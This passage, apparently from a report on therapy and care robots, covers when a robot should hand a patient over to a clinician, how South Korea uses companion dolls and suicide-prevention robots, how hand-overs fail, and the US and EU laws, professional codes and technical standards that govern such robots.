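The formulas also treat every check as equally informative. A patient who said she was safe five minutes ago will probably give the same answer and be more irritated at being asked, so a second check makes sense only if something has changed.

Another simplification is that someone always answers a call. If one call in five goes unanswered, the expected loss from calling for a patient with a 25% risk rises from 0.75 to 5.75. The risk threshold for calling rises only from 4.3% to 5.3%, because a check that uncovers danger also leads to a call that may go unanswered. A clinic with this problem would gain far more by answering its calls than by adjusting the robot's threshold.

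The hardest requirement to meet is a reliable value for *p*. A risk of 0.13% is about one patient in 800, so a developer would need many thousands of sessions to check the robot's estimates at that level. Robot studies typically have a few dozen participants. Until better data exist, a clinic could turn the rule into two instructions: ask every patient one routine question about safety, and call a clinician whenever a sign from an agreed list appears.

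### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers study a similar problem under the name "learning to defer". They train a model both to answer and to recognize which cases it should pass to a human expert. If the model answers, it incurs the cost of its own errors. If it defers, it incurs the cost of the expert's errors plus a charge for the expert's time. The trained model should defer when:

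expected cost of the expert's errors + cost of the expert's time < expected cost of the model's errors

This differs from handing over every case in which the robot is unsure. If the robot can't tell whether the grey figure comes from a graphic novel, a therapist who has never read one may do no better, and asking the teenager would be more useful. If the question is whether this picture is unusual for her, the therapist knows the answer, and the robot should defer even if its confidence about everything else on the page is as high as usual. Unlike the standard method, the three-action rule lets the robot ask the patient, and in that respect it is closer to therapy.

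Training such a model requires many cases that include both the expert's judgment and the correct answer. The Cambridge study of children's stories had one psychologist's judgments but no independent record of which children were in difficulty. A model trained on those data could learn to predict what the psychologist would say, but not when the psychologist was likely to be wrong.

Deferral also fails when a model is confidently mistaken. The Cambridge model made nearly the same errors every time the researchers ran it, so a robot that deferred only when repeated runs disagreed would not have referred most of those cases to a clinician. The method also usually treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, although a therapist may read her tenth alert of the afternoon less carefully than her first.

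### The grey figure, step by step

The hand-over begins before the teenager starts painting, when her therapist, Maria, explains that she will see the painting and read the conversation later, and that the robot will fetch her at once if the teenager might be in danger. Maria also says that the robot asks everyone whether they are safe, so the question will not seem like a reaction to the painting.

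When the teenager looks up from the grey figure, the robot says, "Would you like to tell me about your painting?" It doesn't mention the red lines, to avoid steering her answer. Then it waits longer than it would in ordinary conversation.

If she says the figure is a character from a graphic novel, the robot can ask what she likes about the character and ask the routine safety question later in the session. If she says the figure shows how she felt last winter, the robot can acknowledge how hard that sounds and ask how things are now. If her answer is vague, it should ask directly, "Are you having thoughts of hurting yourself at the moment?"

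Clinicians should write down in advance when the robot should call a clinician immediately. Reasonable criteria would include a patient saying that she wants to die or hurt herself, that she has recently hurt herself, or that someone is hurting her. The robot should also call if she asks for a person, or if it can't complete the check because she doesn't answer, she leaves the room, or the transcript makes no sense.

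If she calmly answers no, the robot can continue, but Maria should see the painting and the answer before the teenager goes home. This intermediate step takes little effort and also covers patients who deny a danger that someone who knows them might recognize.

Suppose instead that the teenager says the figure is her and then falls silent when the robot asks whether she is safe. The robot sends its message and tells her, "I've asked Maria to come. She's next door and should be here in a couple of minutes. You can keep painting, or we can just sit here." It should not promise to keep a secret, assure her that everything will be fine, or ask for details she would have to repeat to Maria. If she objects, the robot can say it understands why she is upset, but it should not cancel the call.

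Maria needs a message she can read while walking down the corridor, such as "Room 3, 2:20 p.m. Painted a figure with red lines on its arms. Said 'that's me.' Did not answer when asked if she is safe now. I am with her." The message quotes the patient and leaves out any diagnosis, risk score or interpretation of the colors. The robot can attach a photograph of the painting and a recording of the last few minutes, in case the transcript is wrong.

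When Maria arrives, the robot repeats what it has passed on so that the teenager can hear it, and then stops talking. The teenager can correct it, and she doesn't have to wonder what the adults know.

If Maria doesn't confirm the message within a minute, the robot should call a second named clinician, and then the front desk, which can send someone in person. If these calls fail, the clinic's ordinary emergency procedure applies. The robot should tell the teenager the truth, for example that Maria hasn't answered and that Sam is on his way. A clinic should not leave a patient alone with the robot during any hour when it can't name two people who are free to respond.

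Afterwards, Maria records whether the call was justified, and over time the clinic can use these records to calculate its robot's positive predictive value. Missed patients are harder to find. In the invented clinic, a random tenth of the 935 sessions without an alarm would include, on average, fewer than one of the four missed patients. Maria would probably find more of them by talking briefly with every patient at the end of the session than by checking the log.

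### Robots that send alerts from people's homes

South Korea already uses robots that pass on what lonely people tell them. Local authorities give older people who live alone a soft, talking doll called Hyodol, which can converse using ChatGPT. Seoulz's *The Robot That Talked a Grandmother Out of Dying* retells a report by the magazine Rest of World about a woman who told her doll, but not her caregiver, doctor or children, that she wanted to die. The doll flagged the remark to her social worker, and within days the woman was referred to a psychiatrist. Months later, she told a community gathering that she no longer wanted to die.

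The hand-over seems to have worked in this case, and no human was there to hear what she said. A single success doesn't show how many such remarks the dolls miss or how often they raise false alarms. A referral within days is quick for long-lasting despair but could be too late for someone in immediate danger.

Even rare errors burden staff when there are this many users. Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026) gives the company's figure of about 14,500 dolls in use. If one user in a hundred triggered a false alarm each week, welfare workers across the country would have to deal with 145 of them.

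Another South Korean project was specifically meant to prevent suicide. Healthcare IT News' *Care robots deployed in South Korea's Chungnam Province for suicide prevention* describes a pilot of ten robots in Cheongyang County, in a province that had the country's highest suicide rate. The robots analyze people's voices and movements and, during the day, notify health centers and guardians of abnormal activity. Unusual movements can have many harmless causes, so these alerts probably need more checking than a plain statement like the one the woman made to her doll.

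A robot in a patient's home has no therapist nearby to fetch, so the patient and the clinic have to agree beforehand whom the robot will contact by day and by night, and when it will give the patient a crisis line number or call emergency services.

### Whom to tell about a child

The red lines on the grey figure could also show what somebody else did to the teenager. In that case, the robot's usual safety question about self-harm would not reveal the danger, and telling her family could put her in more danger.

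Software for conversational AI often has no procedure for this situation. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 17 safety systems for text-based AI and found that none had a category for a user who discloses harm done by someone else. Most categories describe harmful output from the model. The researchers also sent five test messages to six consumer chatbots. No reply met the standard that professionals who interview children use for a partial disclosure, and the chatbots recognized the problem only when the message was explicit and concerned a third person.

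Children rarely disclose abuse so clearly. They tend to do it indirectly and in pieces, often while talking about something else, and they may first test whether they can trust the listener. A robot that uses one of these safety systems could therefore respond to a hint about abuse by talking about painting, and alert no one. Its developers would have to add abuse to the list of reasons for a call and test the robot on hints as well as plain statements.

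Child-safety experts broadly agree that a human should take the next step. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), experts who evaluated text chatbots wanted the chatbots to direct young people to trusted humans instead of refusing to answer or providing the support themselves. For *Expert Insights on Robots for Safeguarding Children*, Levinson, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight specialists in robotics, child technology, psychology and psychiatry, who agreed that robots should not be responsible for judgment calls but could be a valuable addition to a team that protects children.

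Deciding which human the robot should tell is harder. OpenAI lets chatbot users nominate a trusted adult, whom the company notifies if its system detects a risk of self-harm. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* points out that a guardian who monitors a child may violate the child's privacy or even be the person causing the harm. In a clinic, the robot should therefore alert the therapist and leave any contact with the family to her, subject to any legal duties.

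Even well-meant reports to parents can change how a family sees the robot. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), families tried robots that helped parents and children communicate. They compared the robot to a baby monitor or a security camera when it passed on messages for later.

### How hand-overs fail

In hospitals, alarm fatigue means that staff respond slowly, or not at all, because too many alarms are needless. Suppose that Maria opens all 65 alarms from the middle setting in the previous section but only half of the 264 from the most sensitive one. She would then find 16 of the 20 patients in danger with the middle setting, and nine or ten with the most sensitive one.

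The robot would interrupt staff less often if it sent routine concerns in one summary at the end of the session and used the urgent signal only for concerns on the agreed list. A clinic should also track how long staff take to open an alert. A slow rise in that time would be an early sign that they no longer trust the robot.

Therapists can also rely too much on the absence of a flag from the robot. Suppose Maria would identify 18 of the 20 patients in danger if she asked every patient about safety herself. If she starts asking only the patients the robot flags, she can find at most 16, so adding the robot has made her patients less safe. A report of "no concerns" encourages this. A better report would list what the robot asked, what the patient answered and any questions the robot didn't get to.

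Families may make the same mistake at home. A South Korean nurse who recommends Hyodol told AFP, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that the dolls had eased depression in older people living alone. But she worried that relatives might visit less if they felt that a device was looking after their parents. Relatives who stop visiting because the doll has sent no alert will not notice problems such as an empty fridge or a change in a parent's voice.

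The consequences of an alert can also discourage patients from being honest about their distress. *Designing Robots with, not for* (2025) describes workshops in a forensic psychiatric clinic, which treats people with severe mental disorders who have committed violent offenses. Patients, caregivers and therapists helped design a companion robot to monitor stress and help regulate it. Staff in such clinics sometimes isolate highly stressed patients for safety. A patient who expects a stress alert to lead to isolation has good reason to hide stress from the robot.

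The most difficult failure occurs when a patient confides in the robot because no human is listening, and the robot then reports what the patient said. One coach who discussed Pepper thought some clients might prefer a robot, "knowing that it's not going to go anywhere". For such a client, the report breaks the condition on which they spoke, even if it is correct and urgent.

Vulnerable people may be especially likely to confide in this way, so the patients who most need a hand-over may be the least prepared for one. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 22 people, one of whom warned against trusting a well-being robot too much and giving away too much personal information. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people told a robot more about their personal lives when they were stressed, lonely or in a low mood.

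Telling patients beforehand that a human may read or hear what they say is the obvious remedy, but some will then withhold things they might otherwise have told the robot. For example, one user of the Pepper coach, who had experience in robotics, chose carefully what to tell it because researchers would later review the recording.

Clinics should accept that drawback. A patient who discovers that someone was listening without her knowledge may stop confiding in both the robot and the therapist, and the robot can't alert a clinician to a danger she no longer mentions. The therapist can limit the drawback by separating what the robot must report from what it may report. Hyodol's users agree in advance to share certain recordings with their welfare workers, such as those about sleep, mood, meals and pain. The teenager could likewise agree that the robot will always report danger, and decide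 after each session whether Maria sees the rest.

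## What laws, professional codes and standards require

In Illinois, a therapist who let the robot run the painting session described above would probably break the law. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, limits what licensed professionals may let AI do with their clients. European law would allow much of the session in a clinic but restrict it in a school.

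### Illinois and other US states

The Illinois act forbids a licensed professional to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, issue treatment recommendations that the professional has not reviewed, "detect emotions or mental states", or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients. Therapeutic communication includes talking with clients to understand their thoughts and feelings, and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress. The robot therefore could not ask the teenager about her painting, say that last winter sounds hard, or ask whether she has thoughts of hurting herself.

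The ban on detection would apply even to a robot that never spoke. If it watched the teenager's face and privately alerted her therapist, Maria, it would still be detecting a mental state. The act has no exception for emergencies or for output that a professional reviews. A clinic might argue that a robot detects nothing if it only forwards the words "that's me", but that argument is harder to make if the software chooses which words to forward.

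The robot could still help with records. The act allows AI to prepare therapy notes, analyze anonymized data and organize referrals, as long as the professional keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". If the session is recorded or transcribed, the patient or a legal representative must receive written notice of the AI's purpose and give explicit consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement does not count as consent. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

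The ban might not apply to two simpler kinds of robot. Illinois law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, which may not cover a robot that reads out a fixed questionnaire. If a licensed therapist types every sentence the robot says in a Wizard of Oz session, the therapist is arguably the one communicating with the patient.

The act's definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings, and the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company could therefore have a better legal case for selling a talking robot as a self-help product for the home than a therapist would have for using the same software with a patient.

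Nevada's 2025 law bars licensed providers from using AI in direct mental health care and schools from using it to do the mental health work of counselors and psychologists. Utah's 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also restricts the sale of users' health information.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California has required a similar protocol since January 2026. A talking robot that remembers its user and discusses personal matters could count as a companion under these laws, so New York may require a robot used at home to perform the kind of detection that Illinois forbids in therapy. Neither state sets a minimum share of suicidal remarks that the software must detect.

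### Emotion recognition in the European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* place care robots in the medical field outside the ban. A robot in an outpatient clinic may therefore analyze a teenager's face to infer her emotions, subject to other rules, but a robot at her school generally may not.

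The guidelines limit the therapeutic part of the medical exception to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. A system for detecting depression at school or burnout at work would remain prohibited. A NAO robot that looked for depression in pupils' faces would therefore be illegal, while one that only read out a mood questionnaire, the method that worked better in the Cambridge studies, would not be inferring emotions in the prohibited sense.

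VITA, a workplace coach from Cambridge, used employees' facial expressions to help choose its next step. The European Commission treats emotion recognition for assessing employees' well-being as prohibited under the AI Act, so a company in the EU could not safely buy such a coach unless that function was removed. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

The ban and the wider rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotion from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, gestures, typing rhythm and brain waves. They do not cover inferring emotion from the content of a written text. The guidelines do not mention paintings, but by the same reasoning the colors on a finished page probably fall outside the rules, while the way the teenager moves her brush might fall within them. The first Halmstad painting robot would be an emotion recognition system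 because it used a brain-wave headset. Its successor, which analyzed colors and lines, probably would not, even though its guesses about a patient could do just as much harm.

Under the guidelines, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but observing that they are smiling does not. A robot that sends the alert "she is crying" may therefore fall outside rules that apply to one that sends "she is in despair".

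Outside schools and workplaces, the EU AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

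The law firm VdA notes that the amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analyzing them. In December 2026, a clinic in Vienna must therefore tell a patient that the robot is analyzing her face, but the robot's developer has another year before the high-risk rules on accuracy apply.

The table compares how the two sets of rules would probably treat five actions a robot might take. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts. In the EU, data protection law applies to all five actions.

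| What the robot does | Clinic in Illinois | Clinic in the EU | School in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out a fixed questionnaire | Unclear, may not count as AI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keeps a transcript with written consent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Replies with empathy to a disclosure | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Infers sadness from a face or voice | Banned | Allowed, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Banned, with a narrow medical and safety exception |
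| Infers sadness from a painting's colors | Banned | Probably outside the emotion recognition rules | Probably outside the emotion recognition rules |

### When a therapy robot is a medical device

In the United States, a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) defines a device as something intended to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA judges intent from what the maker says, how the product works and how it reaches customers. A robot sold to treat adolescent depression would be a device, but the same robot sold as a painting companion might not be, since the law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to a disease.

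Even when software counts as a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements if it considers the software low-risk. It takes this approach to programs that give people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day" when they feel anxious. A robot could recite such a skill fairly safely. But if it also asked the patient why she was anxious, it would have to respond to whatever she said, and it would no longer be comparable to those programs.

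The maker of a new kind of low- to moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to create a category for it, usually with special requirements such as clinical data. High-risk devices need full premarket approval. No therapy robot built on generative AI appears to have completed either process. By November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page published by a mental health app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorizations by September 2026, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

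How EU law treats a robot also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could when a robot's alerts inform decisions about suicide risk.

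The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system is also high-risk under the AI Act if it needs such an outside assessment, either as a product or as a product's safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that solely assists users or adds convenience, based on the purpose the provider gives it. Software meant to fetch Maria in an emergency would have a safety function, but software meant only to chat about colors might not, even though a patient is just as likely to disclose something to it.

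### What the FDA has said about generative AI

The FDA has asked for advice on generative AI for mental health but has not yet issued rules specific to it. In November 2025, its advisory committee discussed a hypothetical therapy program, built on a language model, that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression for use at home. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records concern that such a device might miss cues a human therapist would recognize. Members also said the risks included worsening symptoms, such as self-harm.

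The committee wanted a health professional to evaluate patients before prescribing the device and to agree with them on a plan in case their symptoms got worse. It suggested a single button that patients could press to get further help. A robot would need an equivalent that works for a patient who has stopped talking, such as a large physical button on the table.

Members were more comfortable with the device treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They thought trials might need to show that a device working alone performs as well as one with human involvement. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials, input from child psychiatrists, and a design for each age group. No robot study described so far comes close to meeting that standard.

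The committee also asked for statistical analyses to consider false negatives, which in therapy are cases where the robot misses a patient's distress. The summary does not mention false alarms, so a developer could follow it closely and still build a robot that overwhelms a clinic with them.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA proposes judging risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions used by patients may need stronger controls, because patients are less able to recognize errors.

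A robot that describes the grey figure to Maria would rank fairly low on the first dimension, and one that decides on its own to continue the session would rank much higher. The second dimension is harder to apply to missed distress, since the robot may produce no output. Regulators would need to count the absence of an alert as an output.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments before the comment period closed on October 19, 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

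### Strict limits and access to care

Supporters of strict limits argue that people in distress should not be the ones to test unproven software. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois department that enforces the act, said that residents deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" and not from programs whose responses harm patients, as Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* reports. A flat ban is also easy to understand and enforce, whereas a rule that allowed only "safe" empathy would require someone to measure it. The state also said it aimed to protect the jobs of behavioral health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

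One counterargument to concerns about robots replacing therapists is that many people don't have a therapist. According to the FDA, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and many do not get consistent treatment. Its committee saw possible benefits for rural areas and for young people who fear stigma or whose parents object to therapy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents device makers and AI developers, but the shortage of care is real.

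Improving access to care is a good argument for using a robot only if the robot helps, and there is still little evidence that it does. In the California trial, distress fell most with worksheets, which are cheaper than robots and legal everywhere. The access argument is weakest for patients in acute danger, because where no therapist is available, a robot that correctly detects the danger may have nobody to call except the emergency services.

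The Illinois act nevertheless seems too broad in one respect. A rural clinic short of therapists could use a robot to ask every patient an agreed safety question and connect anyone who gives a worrying answer to a therapist by video. The therapist could help more patients and would still make the clinical judgments, but the act appears to forbid this if the robot uses AI. A narrower law could let robots ask set questions and forward the answers, while still banning automated diagnosis and treatment.

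### Who is responsible when the robot hears a disclosure

A robot holds no professional license, and professional codes do not bind it. If the teenager tells the robot something in confidence, Maria and the clinic are responsible for the duties that follow.

The American Art Therapy Association's ethical principles treat a client's artwork as protected information, so a robot's photograph of a client's painting deserves the same care as a therapy note. The principles allow therapists to break confidentiality when a client or someone else is in immediate and severe danger. In the United Kingdom, art therapists must register with the Health and Care Professions Council. Its standards let them delegate work only to someone with the knowledge, skills and experience to do it safely, and require them to keep supervising. The council wrote that rule with people in mind, and a therapist who left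 a robot to judge a painting would struggle to show that she had met it.

The law may also require a therapist to act. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim when they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Other states' rules vary, and some permit a warning without requiring one. When patients are a danger to themselves, therapists owe them the ordinary duty of competent care. US states require therapists to report suspected child abuse.

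These duties depend on what a professional knows or should know, which is less clear when a patient has spoken only to a robot. Suppose the teenager tells the robot at 2:20 p.m. that a relative hits her, and Maria reads the log at 6 p.m. Maria could say that she had no suspicion until then, but a court might find that a clinic that leaves a robot with patients has to check what they tell it. Until the law is clearer, clinics would be wise to treat anything said to the robot as said to their staff.

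Responsibility for an error should depend on where it arose. If Maria left a patient alone with the robot after a bad week, that was her clinical decision. If an alert went to a screen nobody was watching, the clinic failed to organize its staff. If the software turned "hurt yourself" into "dirt yourself", the developer is at least partly at fault. The Illinois rule of full professional responsibility gives therapists a strong reason to supervise, but it also makes them answer for software they cannot inspect.

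The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give European patients a clearer claim against developers. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients can claim for medically recognized damage to their psychological health, but not for merely being upset by a robot's reply. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

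### Technical standards

ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with physical dangers such as collisions, unstable movement and electrical faults. Its 2014 edition, which ISO has been revising to cover service robots more generally, excludes robots that are medical devices. A care-home robot could meet the standard's speed and force requirements and still respond badly to a resident's distress, for example by telling someone who is grieving to cheer up.

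The British standard BS 8611, revised in 2023, covers psychological harm. It provides guidance on identifying ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of trust and overdependence, and on reducing the resulting risks as designers would physical ones. For the painting robot, a designer might list "patient believes the robot will keep a secret" as a hazard and an explanation before the session as the remedy. The standard does not set a test that a robot can pass or fail.

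IEEE 7014, published in 2024, is the standard that most closely fits robots that respond to feelings. It covers systems with "emulated empathy", which identify, respond to or simulate emotional states, and sets out ethical practices for designing and using them. A developer who followed it would have to consider whether the robot software's conclusions about a patient's emotions are justified, and what users understand about the software.

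None of the three standards sets a maximum rate of missed distress or a pass mark for replies to a disclosure. A useful test would have to define both. For example, testers could play the robot a fixed set of spoken disclosures, including mumbled, interrupted and indirect ones. Clinicians who had not seen the robot's internal ratings could then judge its replies. The test would also need harmless stories and dark but harmless paintings, because otherwise a robot that called a therapist every time would get a perfect score.

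### Errors that no rule covers

False alarms receive the least attention. New York's and California's laws on AI companions require a response to suicidal remarks but don't limit how often systems may respond by mistake. The EU's high-risk rules will require developers to state their systems' accuracy, but a system can have high overall accuracy even when most of its alarms are false, as was the case with the Cambridge story-scoring model.

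The rules also leave a gap when a robot misinterprets a patient's art. Outside Illinois and states with similar bans, a robot could tell a teenager that her painting is about hurting herself without breaking any rule written for that situation. The EU's emotion recognition rules probably do not apply to the painting, and medical device law applies only if the robot has a medical purpose. Art therapists' training and supervision discourage them from imposing meanings on patients' work, but robot developers do not answer to a comparable profession.

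The rules also don't cover clumsy replies to disclosures the robot understood correctly, and most don't address whether anyone reads the robot's alerts. Reporting systems are unlikely to reveal either problem. US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, but they would not normally have to report that a patient had quietly stopped confiding in her therapist. If the robot is sold as a wellness product, its maker usually doesn't have to report even the serious cases to the FDA.
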